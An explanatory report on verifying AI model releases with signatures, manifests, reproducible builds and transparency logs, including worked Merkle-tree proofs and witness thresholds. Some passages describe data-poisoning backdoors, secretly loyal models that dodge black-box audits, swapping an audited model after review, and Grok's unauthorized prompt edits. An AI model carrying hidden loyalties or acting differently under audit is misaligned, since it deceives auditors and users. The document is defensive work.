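# Transparency logs and reproducible builds for AI model releases

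## What signatures, logs and repeatable builds each prove

Transparency logs and reproducible builds let outsiders check software they did not write. A transparency log is a public record that its operator can add to, but nobody can change or remove an entry without detection. A reproducible build produces the same bytes whenever anyone repeats it from the same source in the specified environment. Publishers use both alongside digital signatures, and much of this machinery was built in response to particular break-ins. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes two examples. The 2011 hack of DigiNotar, which issued certificates that browsers use to recognize websites, led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for such certificates. The 2020 attack on the software vendor SolarWinds led to Sigstore, which logs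 software signatures.

An AI model also reaches its users through files, which people can swap in much the same ways as an ordinary program's files. Unlike with an ordinary program, nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its files, and many of its users never have the files.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length output called a digest. The commonly used SHA-256 produces 256 bits whether the input is one letter or a terabyte. The US standards agency NIST calls such a function secure when nobody can feasibly find an input that matches a given digest, or two different inputs with the same digest. Any change to a file almost certainly changes its digest, so two people can check whether their copies of an enormous file match by comparing 64 hexadecimal characters. Hashing is fast enough to use even on the largest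 models. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed all the files of Llama-3.1-405B, about 2,276 GB, in 32 minutes on a large server, and the 14 GB of the small model gemma-2b in under a second.

Matching digests show that two files are the same, but a publisher needs a digital signature to show who made them. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), a signer has a secret private key and a public key that anyone may know. The signer hashes the file, runs the digest and the private key through the signature algorithm, and sends the resulting signature with the file. The recipient hashes the file again and checks the signature against the new digest and the public key. The check fails if the file has changed or if someone signed it with a different private key. The signer also cannot easily deny the signature later, which is useful when the signer is the party under suspicion. All of this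 depends on the private key staying secret, because a thief who has it can make signatures as valid as the owner's.

Signature schemes rely on mathematical problems that nobody has managed to solve quickly, and AI has begun to make it less certain that those problems will stay hard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with Claude, that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack affects no system in production. In late November, Wheatley's *Cryptography researchers form new group* (2026) reported that cryptographers were organizing amid speculation that AI might break encryption. Anyone setting up a log to hold evidence for a decade should probably plan for a change of algorithm during that time.

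### What a model release consists of

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold nearly everything the model has learned. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 140 GB. Training software saves the weights at intervals as checkpoints, and a release starts from one of these.

Many people who run models on their own machines use a quantized copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, explain how this works in GGUF, a popular file format for such copies. The conversion program divides the weights into small blocks and picks a scale for each block. It then replaces each weight with a small integer code, and the software that runs the model later recovers the weight approximately:

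$$\text{weight} \approx \text{scale} \times \text{code}$$

With a quantization scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.137 is stored as the code 7 and read back as 0.14. Some variants also store a minimum for each block. At four bits per weight, the 140 GB file shrinks to about 35 GB, plus the scales. The model behaves nearly as before, but the new file has a different digest, so the publisher's signature on the original weights does not verify for it.

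The serving stack is everything between the weights and the reply. It includes the inference engine (the program that does the arithmetic), the template that puts a user's message in the format the model expects, any hidden system prompt, the filters, and the routing that decides which model receives a request. The same weights can give quite different answers under a different system prompt, so checking only the weights leaves much of what shapes the reply unchecked. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) examines an attack that works partly through templates. Publishers often sign the weights or the packaged program but keep editing the templates afterward, which gives an attacker a chance to tamper with them. Signing the whole bundle, and verifying it when the model runs, blocks the attack.

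Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and hash them. Users of a closed model have no file to hash, because its provider keeps the weights secret and offers the model only through its own service.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

| Question | Method | What the checker compares |
|---|---|---|
| Did this file come from the named publisher? | Signature | The signature with the file's digest and the publisher's public key |
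| Did everyone get the same file? | Transparency log | The file's digest with an entry in a public record |
| Does the file follow from the stated source? | Reproducible build | The published file with a copy rebuilt from the source |
| Is this file what the server is running? | Attestation or proof | Evidence from the server with the published digest |

A valid signature does not show whether the publisher also signed a different file for someone else. If a company signs two different files, both named version 1.0, and sends one to its auditor and the other to its customers, both signatures will verify.

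A log exposes a model version aimed at one person, provided that users check their files against the log and somebody reads it. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose recording model signatures in a public log so that people who download a model can be sure they see the same version as everyone else. The log protects users from tampered models only if publishers watch it for signatures they did not intend to make. An entry also doesn't certify quality, because a publisher could log a backdoored model and send it to everybody without the log showing anything wrong. Certificate Transparency has the same limit. It lets a website's owner find a bad certificate and hold the issuer to account, but it doesn't guarantee that a logged certificate is good.

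Neither signatures nor logs connect a file to its source. The Reproducible Builds project's *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the specified files bit for bit. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* notes that when several people do this independently, they can agree on a correct result and treat any other file as suspect. The method suits the inference engine, which is ordinary software, better than it suits weights, because repeating a training run costs about as much as the original did. The practical alternative for weights is to repeat only the later steps. A checker takes the finished full-precision weights, quantizes them again, and compares the result with the released file byte for byte.

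A match in that comparison shows that whoever made the quantized copy added nothing during the conversion. Liu and Tsai point out that a signature on the copy cannot show this, since a dishonest converter can validly sign a backdoored file. But a match doesn't show that the full-precision weights are safe. If someone designed them to misbehave after quantization, an honest conversion reproduces the bad file exactly and the check passes.

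Signatures, logs and repeatable builds apply to files, but a person who uses a model through a service receives text. Linking that text to a file takes evidence from the server. This can come from remote attestation (a hardware-signed statement of which software a machine has loaded), a mathematical proof about the computation, or somebody recomputing a sample of the replies. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a recap by the research organization FAR.AI, describes the limitations of each method. Attestation requires trust in the chip's maker, proofs have historically run many orders of magnitude slower than the model itself, and recomputation requires a model that gives the same output when run again. Even convincing evidence shows only that the server runs the file with a certain digest, not that the file is trustworthy.

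A dangerous model can pass every one of these checks. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A publisher that unknowingly trained on such documents would sign the resulting model and log it once, and other people would quantize it faithfully and serve it as promised. Only an examination of the model's behavior or internals could find the backdoor. If evaluators have examined a model, though, the checks can show that their findings apply to the model people are using.

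### One release, from checkpoint to reply

Suppose that a company trains a 70-billion-weight model named Larch, which passes through these stages:

training checkpoint → audited version → published weights → quantized copy → server → reply

Someone can tamper with a model during training, before there is any file to compare. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention reports from October 2024 that ByteDance had fired an intern for interfering with a training process. Any such interference with Larch's training would end up in the checkpoint, which every later comparison uses as its reference.

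The company next sends a copy to an outside evaluator, who spends three weeks on it. Meanwhile the company's engineers keep fine-tuning, and they ship a different version from the one the evaluator has. This may be innocent. But if the evaluator calls the model "Larch" in the report and gives no digest, readers can't tell whether the report describes the released model. If the report included a digest, anyone with the weights could check.

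Then the company uploads the weights to a model hub, a website where people download models. An attacker can get into the company's account with a stolen login, and Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who discovered 1,681 leaked access tokens for the hub Hugging Face. An attacker can also use another account to upload a malicious model under a name similar to the company's, or the hub can alter the file. A user can detect all three by checking the signature, if they know whose key to expect.

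Next someone, usually from outside the company, makes a four-bit copy small enough to run on cheaper machines. The company's signature does not cover this copy. A hosting firm then downloads the copy to its servers, and the file can change again during the download. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), NVIDIA signs the models in its catalog, but enforcing a signature check when a server downloads a model is still manual work. A hosting firm that skips this step gains nothing from the signature. The hosting firm then adds its own template and system prompt, which the evaluator never saw.

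The last substitution doesn't require tampering with files. A router can send a user's question to a smaller, cheaper model instead of Larch, and the user sees only the reply. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that would sign a model's outputs so that people could attribute them to a specific set of weights.

### Who might make the substitution

The choice among signatures, logs and repeatable builds depends more on where in the release process an attacker has access than on who the attacker is. Banerjee and Aarne sort the attackers of AI systems by identity, into nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organizations.

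Signatures work best against an outsider who replaces files, because the outsider lacks the private key. If the outsider steals the key, the publisher may still notice a signature in the log that none of its staff made.

An insider uses legitimate access to alter the files. A state that steals an engineer's credentials gains the same access, and an AI agent with permission to edit the training code already has it. The publisher's signature offers little protection here, since the company's own systems will sign the altered file. Independent rebuilding offers more, because the insider would also have to corrupt the public source or every rebuilder. According to Reproducible Builds, it also makes the people who produce releases less useful targets for threats and coercion.

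The hardest adversary to defend against is a publisher that serves something other than what the auditors examined. It owns the private key, decides what to log, and, for a closed model, runs the servers. It might simply want to save money by serving a smaller quantized copy at busy hours. Users can check an open-weight model by hashing their download and comparing the digest with the auditor's. For a closed model, they need evidence from inside the publisher's data center, which the publisher can influence.

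*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The actor might be a hostile state or an executive at the company that built the model. If officials, journalists and a large share of the public rely on one model for advice, whoever controls it could bias many decisions at once. An accidental and fairly mild case occurred in July 2025. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recounts that xAI's Grok 4 looked up the stated views of Elon Musk, the company's founder, before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behavior and described it as unintended.

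A controller who wanted a secretly loyal model could try to hide the loyalty from the auditors, which may be feasible. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small models to favor a particular principal under specific conditions, and auditors who could only query the models mostly failed to tell them from ordinary ones. But auditors might still discover the loyalty, especially if they can inspect the weights. The controller could avoid that risk by submitting a neutral model for audit and replacing it afterward. Sometimes changing the system prompt would be enough, which would leave the digest of the weights the same. Repeated testing of the public service would catch a crude replacement, but would probably miss one that showed its loyalty only when talking with certain users or about a few subjects.

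## List, hash and sign everything in the release

A model's behavior depends on more than its weights, so a publisher who wants outsiders to be able to check a release should list everything that affects the replies, record a digest for each item, and sign the list, called the manifest. Signing the manifest takes seconds, but making it complete is harder. If an item is missing, it can change without causing a digest mismatch.

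### What belongs in the manifest

| Component | What it does | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Weight files | Hold the numbers that training adjusted | A digest for each file |
| Configuration | Gives the number and size of the model's layers | Digest |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into the numbered pieces (tokens) that the model reads | Digest |
| Chat template | Arranges messages in the format the model expects | Digest |
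| Adapters | Add small sets of extra weights to a base model | Digests of the adapter and its base model |
| System prompt | Gives the model hidden instructions before the user's message | Digest of the exact text, including descriptions of tools |
| Sampling defaults | Set how randomly the model picks each token and how long it reasons | The values |
| Safety filters | Block or alter requests and replies | Digests of the filter models, and their thresholds |
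| Routing rules | Decide which model and which servers handle a request | Digests of the rules and of every model they can choose |
| Inference engine | Does the arithmetic | Digest of the program, plus the compiler version and type of chip |

The weights, configuration, tokenizer and template are already files, so anyone with a copy can hash them. Sampling defaults and routing rules may exist only as settings inside a running service, in which case the publisher has to write them to a file first. System prompts are harder to hash because services often insert the date or the user's name. The publisher can hash the text with placeholders in those positions and list the rules for filling them in.

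An adapter's effect depends on the base model it is applied to. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) argues that an integrity check has to cover both and preserve the link between them. Otherwise somebody could attach a genuine adapter to the wrong base model.

Often no single party can sign the whole list. The company that made Larch, the running example, can sign the files it uploads. The hosting firm chooses the system prompt, filters and engine, so it should sign a second manifest that cites the digest of the first. Disclosure of system prompts was patchy even where one company both made and hosted the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (July 2025) found no disclosure for the frontier systems of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, or for the services that DeepSeek and Meta hosted themselves.

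### Incidents that left the weights unchanged

In May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, responded to questions about ordinary subjects with unprompted comments about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to xAI's statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said the change bypassed its code review, but did not name the person or explain how they got around the review.

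The change to Grok's prompt would have altered a digest of the prompt but not a digest of the weights. A server that refused to load prompts without a valid release signature might have blocked the change. A company could not rely on this, though, because someone who can bypass code review may also be able to bypass the signature check.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, so that anyone could review each change. Two months later Grok posted antisemitic replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to an "upstream code path" on July 7 had altered the bot's behavior. xAI also quoted prompt text that it held partly responsible, and the programmer Simon Willison noticed that this text appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI was copying prompts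 to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended publishing them automatically at each deployment. The same advice applies to a manifest: the deployment system should generate it from the files it is about to load.

Malice is not necessary for this kind of change. In August and September 2025, three bugs degraded the replies of Anthropic's Claude models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes the company's account:

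- A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on August 31.
- A misconfiguration of servers running on Google's TPU chips corrupted output from Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 on August 25–28, and from Sonnet 4 until September 2.
- A compiler bug affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. It disrupted the step that picks out the most probable next tokens.

Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the first Sonnet 4 problem to August 5, about a month before the fix. Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades quality because of demand, and that users' reports helped it find the bugs.

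A manifest would not have identified these bugs, because Anthropic's own systems deployed the faulty software. It could have given users dates to compare with their complaints, at least for changes to routing and server settings. It might not have helped with the latent compiler bug, because a fault can stay hidden in an unchanged compiler until some other change exposes it.

In a later case, the company changed settings on purpose. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints in spring 2026 about its coding tool to three changes. On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On March 26 it shipped a caching change with a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. On April 16 it added a system prompt line limiting most final responses to 100 words, and a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance.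 Each change reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. A company that serves several configurations at once needs a manifest for each.

### What providers disclose about changes

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) studied how much outsiders can learn about such changes. They define a silent update as a change that materially affects users without public disclosure tying it to a named version and date. They assessed nine companies that serve their own models and seven hosts that serve other people's. Their checklist has 29 questions about subjects such as version names, changelogs, retirement of old models and safety evaluations, plus four more for hosts. One author scored the answers from public documents and ordinary API access (the interface through which programs query a model), and the other audited the evidence.

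| Property | Providers with it |
|---|---|
| Version or date in model identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documented way to pin an exact version | 5 of 9 |
| Public list of which version each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Changelog that flags safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| Safety evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1 of 9, partially |
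| Way to trace an API reply to the evaluation of that version | 0 of 9 |
| Disclosure of the exact version behind the chatbot | 0 of 7 |

The average score was 16.4 out of 37. More importantly, the table shows that most companies publish safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the results apply to the model they are using. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but doesn't specify which dated API version, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", the evaluators tested. Anthropic came closest by stating that it had evaluated the final released version of Opus 4.7, though some of its dangerous-capability figures are the highest from several internal versions.

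A model can also change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek kept the identifier "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. The hosting service Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its content, and Abraham and Bucknall take this as evidence that tying an identifier to an exact version is practical. It is practical, but a user who sees the hash in an API still has to trust Replicate to run the files that the hash identifies.

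The study measures disclosure, so a low score is not evidence of misconduct. Small differences in rank probably mean little because there was only one scorer. The zero scores are more reliable because the study included a specific search for counterexamples. It proposes that companies log every change to prompts, filters, routing, tool access and similar components within a fixed period. A manifest for each deployment would supply most of that record.

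### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a standard format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a single signature that covers weights, configuration, tokenizer and other files together. For Larch, the process would run as follows:

1. The company hashes every file in the release.
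2. It lists each file's path beside its digest.
3. It puts the list into a canonical form, meaning one fixed layout, so that the same entries always produce the same bytes.
4. It signs the list and saves the signature in a separate file, leaving the model files as they were.
5. A user who downloads Larch checks that the signer is the one they expect, and then checks the signature on the list.
6. The user hashes the downloaded files, compares each digest with the list, and refuses to load the model if any differ.

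The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends signing one list of all the files rather than signing each file separately. With separate signatures, an attacker could combine the current weights with an old, flawed chat template, and every signature would verify. Signing the whole list prevents this by specifying which versions belong together. A verifier should also reject files that are not on the list, since an attacker could otherwise add a program to the model's folder without altering anything the company signed.

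The coalition advises signing the model as soon as training ends and again at publication. If an insider altered the model in between, comparing the two signed lists would show the change. Users should verify the model as late as possible, ideally just before loading it. Even then, if the software hashes the file on disk and reads it again to load it, an attacker could swap the file between the two reads. To prevent this, Spoczynski and Melara propose hashing the weights on the graphics processor that runs them.

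### Hashing 800 GB

A model with 400 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 800 GB. The time needed to hash it depends on the processor and the disk:

$$t \approx \frac{S}{\min(n h,\; d)}$$

Here $S$ is the total size, $n$ is the number of processor cores, $h$ is the hashing speed of one core, and $d$ is the read speed of the disk.

Spoczynski and Melara say that hashing a 100 GB model with SHA-256 takes "several minutes" on an ordinary processor. If that means four minutes of serial hashing, the speed is about 0.42 GB per second, and hashing 800 GB would take 32 minutes.

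Meiklejohn and colleagues split large files into chunks and hashed the chunks in parallel. A server with 128 virtual processors hashed 1 TB in 800 seconds, or 1.25 GB per second. At that rate, 800 GB would take just under 11 minutes. The disk was the main bottleneck. When the whole model fitted in memory, the same server hashed 47.7 GB in 1.73 seconds, and at that speed 800 GB would take 29 seconds. By these figures, about three cores could have hashed data as fast as the disk supplied it.

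The signature adds almost no time. Meiklejohn and colleagues measured about half a second for signing, mostly spent contacting the log, and about 6 milliseconds for verification. Users can also save time by hashing only the files they load, which can be much smaller than the full repository. The repository for Llama-3.1-405B is nearly three times as large as its 405 billion weights would be at two bytes each.

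Chunking does change the digest. In place of the hash of the file, the program computes the hash of the chunks' hashes joined end to end:

$$H\big(H(C_1)\,\|\,H(C_2)\,\|\cdots\|\,H(C_n)\big)$$

Two people who use different chunk sizes will get different digests for identical files, so the manifest has to state the method and the chunk size.

### Harmless changes that alter a digest

Comparing digests shows that a file has changed, but not whether the change is important. The SHA-256 digest of "hello world" begins with b94d27b9, and adding a line break at the end changes that to a948904f. Reordering the settings in a configuration file or correcting a description in a weight file's header also changes the file's digest, though the model computes exactly what it did before. Saving the same weights in 40 files instead of 30 changes every entry in the list.

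Frequent false alarms would teach users to ignore mismatches. Publishers can reduce false alarms by finishing all edits before signing and by keeping descriptions out of the weight files. A separate digest for each file also helps, because users can see that the weights are the same if only the README's digest has changed. The publisher should still issue a new signed manifest for each correction, since users cannot safely guess which edits were harmless.

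### Signing without a long-lived key

With an ordinary key pair, the publisher has to protect the private key for years and tell users if a thief gets it. Sigstore, the software-signing system introduced earlier, avoids this by using a new key for each signature. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe the steps:

1. The signer logs in to an identity provider, such as Google or Microsoft, and receives a token confirming who they are.
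2. The signer's computer creates a temporary key pair.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate linking the public key to that identity. It is typically valid for 10 minutes.
4. The signer signs the manifest and sends the signature and certificate to a public log.
5. The log returns proof that it has recorded the entry, and the signer can discard the private key.

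A user can verify the signature years later, because the recorded time shows that the signer made it while the certificate was valid. The signer can be a person or an automated process. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes certificates for the process that trains a model, which would let a company require that releases come from its training system rather than an employee's laptop.

With Sigstore, the risk is a compromised account rather than a stolen key. A thief who can log in as the publisher, or a dishonest identity provider, could get a valid certificate, but their signatures would appear in the log. An ordinary key pair needs no outside service to sign and can stay on an offline machine, but a thief may be able to use a stolen key without leaving a public trace. OpenSSF's format accepts both methods, as well as private Sigstore installations for companies that don't want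 to reveal an unreleased model. For a public release, Sigstore is probably the better default, since few publishers manage keys well over many years.

### Who signs models now

Publishers have mostly skipped signing when it meant extra work. The model hub Hugging Face lets them sign uploads with their own keys, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research finding that fewer than 2% of its models were signed this way. The main repository for Python software dropped a similar option because few people used it and many of the signatures could not be verified.

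Automatic signing avoids this problem. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. Users following its instructions check these signatures against NVIDIA's certificate, even for models that other companies trained, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. A successful check therefore shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but a user would need a digest from Meta to check whether it matches Meta's release. Users following the instructions also download the certificate from NVIDIA's own servers, so an attacker who controlled those servers could replace the model, signature and certificate together. Users can guard against this by saving the certificate in advance or confirming it through another channel.

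OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Google's model hub Kaggle signed each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, and recorded the signature in Sigstore's log. Uploaders didn't have to do anything extra. But because Kaggle both confirms the uploader's identity and signs the model, users have to trust it to handle the upload honestly, and the signature protects them only against changes made afterward.

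### When a valid signature misleads

Anyone can sign a model, so an attacker who uploads an altered copy of Larch can give it a valid signature through Sigstore with a personal email account. For this reason, OpenSSF's verification command requires the user to specify both the expected identity and the identity provider. A script defeats this check if it reads the expected identity from the signature file that came with the model. The company should publish its signing identity on its own website and in its documentation, where an intruder at the hub cannot change it.

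An abandoned account name can let a stranger impersonate the original publisher. Suppose Larch's company closes its hub account, and the hub later lets a stranger register the same name. Programs that download the model by name will then fetch whatever the stranger uploads. If the hub signs uploads using account names, the stranger's model will also carry a valid signature from the expected identity. A hub can prevent this by never reissuing names or by signing with a permanent account number. Users can protect themselves by recording the manifest's digest when they first approve the model and rejecting any manifest under that name with a different digest.

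Automatic signing has the same weakness when someone steals a login, because the hub will sign the thief's uploads too. Meiklejohn and colleagues note that some maintainers have access to hundreds of models, so one stolen login can affect many of them.

A dishonest publisher can sign a manifest that lists a neutral system prompt and then serve a different one, or it can leave a filter off the list. The Coalition for Secure AI treats a signature as a claim by a named party, and expects users to stop trusting anyone who makes a false claim. That works only if someone can find out that the claim is false, which is much harder when the model is closed.

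A publisher could sign one manifest for its auditor and a different one for its customers. To guard against this, the auditor should keep the signed manifest and print its digest in the audit report. If a customer finds a different signed manifest for the same version, the two signatures together are evidence against the publisher.

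## Enter the release in a public log

An auditor and a customer who hold different manifests for the same version will discover the difference only if they compare them. If the publisher enters the manifest's digest in a transparency log, both can check their copies against the same public record.

### How the Merkle tree works

Transparency logs keep their entries in a Merkle tree, a structure that condenses any number of entries into a single digest called the root. Suppose that a log has eight entries and the third is for Larch. The operator hashes each entry to get the digests $h_1$ to $h_8$, then joins neighboring digests and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one digest is left:

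$$
\begin{aligned}
h_{12} &= H(h_1 \| h_2), \quad h_{34} = H(h_3 \| h_4), \quad h_{56} = H(h_5 \| h_6), \quad h_{78} = H(h_7 \| h_8)\\
h_{1\text{-}4} &= H(h_{12} \| h_{34}), \quad h_{5\text{-}8} = H(h_{56} \| h_{78})\\
R_8 &= H(h_{1\text{-}4} \| h_{5\text{-}8})
\end{aligned}
$$

Changing one letter of any entry changes that entry's digest, then the digest of the pair containing it, and so on up to the root $R_8$. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries, and this signed statement is called a checkpoint. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies the full scheme for website certificates. In that scheme, the operator also puts one byte in front of each entry and a different byte in front of each pair before hashing them, so that no one can pass off a pair of digests as an entry.

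A user who has Larch's entry and a checkpoint can confirm that the entry is in the log without downloading the other seven. The inclusion proof consists of three digests: $h_4$, $h_{12}$ and $h_{5\text{-}8}$. The user hashes Larch's entry to get $h_3$, combines $h_3$ with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, combines $h_{12}$ with $h_{34}$ to get $h_{1\text{-}4}$, and combines $h_{1\text{-}4}$ with $h_{5\text{-}8}$ to get the root. If this root matches the one in the checkpoint, the entry is in the log. To fake a proof for a missing entry, an attacker would have to break the hash function.

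When four more entries arrive, the new root is $R_{12} = H(R_8 \| h_{9\text{-}12})$. Someone who kept the old checkpoint needs only one digest, $h_{9\text{-}12}$, to confirm that the new tree contains the old one unchanged. This case is unusually easy because eight is a power of two, so the old root is a node in the new tree.

When two more entries bring the total to 14, a person who kept $R_{12}$ needs three digests: $R_8$, $h_{9\text{-}12}$ and $h_{13,14}$. They do two calculations:

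$$
R_{12} = H(R_8 \| h_{9\text{-}12}), \qquad R_{14} = H\big(R_8 \,\|\, H(h_{9\text{-}12} \| h_{13,14})\big)
$$

Suppose someone holds the log's root from when it had 12 entries and wants to check a newer root. The operator gives them a list of digests, called a consistency proof, and they compute two roots from it. The first must match the root they already hold, and the second must match the new one. Both calculations use the same digests for the first 12 entries, so if both roots match, the operator can't have changed any of those entries in between.

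An inclusion proof for a log with $n$ entries contains at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ digests, because each one moves the user up a level and each level has half as many digests as the one below. For a billion entries, the proof is at most 30 digests of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes, whereas a list of all the digests would take 32 GB. A consistency proof can contain one more digest.

### Certificate Transparency

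The largest system of such logs is Certificate Transparency, which covers website certificates. Any certificate authority that a browser trusts can issue a certificate for any site, so a break-in at one authority can endanger every site. The attackers who broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar in 2011 forged a certificate for Google's sites and used it to impersonate Gmail to users in Iran. Google noticed because it had "pinned" its certificates, meaning that the browser had a list of which ones to expect. Pinning is hard to extend to the whole web, so in 2013 a Google team developed Certificate Transparency, in which authorities submit their certificates to public logs and site owners can check the logs for any they didn't request.

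Certificate authorities use the logs because browsers reject certificates that lack evidence of logging. Without that pressure, they could have ignored the logs, much as most model publishers have ignored signing. According to Blauzvern's *The Architecture of Accountability*, Chrome introduced a logging requirement in 2015. The requirement was extended to ordinary website certificates in April 2018, according to the certificate authority DigiCert. Under Chrome's current policy, a certificate valid for up to 180 days needs signed receipts from two logs, and a longer-lived one needs three. At least two of the logs must have different operators.

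Some DigiCert customers asked it to keep their certificates out of the logs because the certificates contained domain names they wanted to keep private. DigiCert allowed this, but visitors to those sites saw browser warnings. It ended the exception on June 1, 2026. AI companies will probably want a similar exception when a log entry would reveal the name of an unreleased model.

The receipt is weaker than an inclusion proof because it is only the log's promise to add the certificate, and Hardenize points out that a log might not keep that promise. Chrome has therefore audited receipts since March 2021. Its engineers also run a program that checks the logs for availability, inclusion and consistency, partly in near real time (Acer, 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*).

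### Cheaper logs since 2025

Until recently, few organizations could afford to run a certificate log. Cloudflare counted only six operators, including itself. The original design, specified in 2013 as RFC 6962, made operators answer each request for a proof from a large database. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that the nonprofit certificate authority Let's Encrypt was spending almost a million dollars a year on its logs. Each log covered six months or a year of certificates and took up 7–10 TB. People who read whole logs to look for bad certificates sometimes overloaded the database, so operators limited how fast they could read.

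A newer design stores the tree as static files called tiles, each holding up to 256 digests or entries. Any ordinary file host can serve tiles, and readers compute the proofs themselves. The newer logs also add a certificate before they return the receipt, which takes a few seconds. Older logs typically had 24 hours to add it, and important ones missed that deadline several times.

McPherrin's *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* reports that Filippo Valsorda, who led the new design, runs such a log on one server for an estimated $10,000 a year. McPherrin expected that Let's Encrypt's own new logs might cost more, but far less than the old ones.

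The change to static logs was quick. Chrome began accepting them in 2025, at first only if each certificate also had a receipt from a log of the old type. That November, DeBlasio's *Discussion* (2025) proposed dropping this condition because three operators already had static logs in Chrome's program and many of the major monitors could read them. Chrome's policy no longer includes it. Let's Encrypt stopped adding certificates to its old logs at the end of November 2025 and scheduled their shutdown for February 28, 2026. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*, updated in September 2026, lists only static logs.

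A log of model releases would be much smaller than any of these. Google's log of Android apps had 1,797,152 entries when Google archived it, and they fit into two files of at most 200 MiB each. Logging every quantized copy and every change to a system prompt would therefore take little storage.

### Split views and witnesses

The two proofs show that an entry is in *a* tree and that this tree only grows, but they don't show that everyone sees the same tree. A dishonest operator can create a split view by keeping two trees, one with Larch's real manifest and one with a doctored manifest, and showing the second only to a chosen victim. Both trees would pass every check described so far.

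The operator then has to keep the victim from ever comparing checkpoints with users of the public tree. If the victim sees a checkpoint from that tree, no consistency proof can connect it to the one they hold, and the two signed checkpoints are evidence of fraud that anyone can verify. Users can look for a split view by exchanging checkpoints. Source Spotter's *Checksum Database Auditor*, for example, lets programmers who use Go upload the latest checkpoint their computer has seen and compare it with an independent copy of Go's log. But few people will do this unprompted, and those who do may learn of the attack only after they have run the file.

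Witnesses can prevent the attack instead. A witness remembers the last checkpoint it signed for a log and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between them. The user's software then rejects any checkpoint that lacks enough witness signatures. If there are $n$ witnesses and the software requires $k$ signatures, two conflicting trees need $k$ signatures each, and an honest witness will sign for only one of them. So the number of witnesses that must cheat is at least

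$$2k - n$$

while up to $n - k$ can be offline without stopping anything.

| Witnesses | Signatures required | Must cheat for a split view | Can be offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 15 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

If the software requires signatures from half of the witnesses or fewer, the log's operator can present a split view without corrupting any witness, by showing each tree to a different half of them. The operator can do the same if users and the people who monitor the log rely on entirely separate groups of witnesses.

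These numbers assume that the witnesses are independent. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a network of 15 devices called ArmoredWitnesses, which trusted custodians keep. A single Google team, TrustFabric, operates the network, so the 15 devices may give a user worried about Google little more protection than one would. More organizations have begun to run witnesses, but some witnesses aren't ready for serious use. Google warns that nobody should rely on its development witnesses "for any reason", and Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a test instance that is likely to have bugs.

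Witnesses also don't inspect the contents of entries, so they would sign a checkpoint covering a backdoored model, or two different manifests for the same version of Larch.

### Three logs for software

| Log | What an entry contains | Who checks it | What happens to an unlogged file |
|---|---|---|---|
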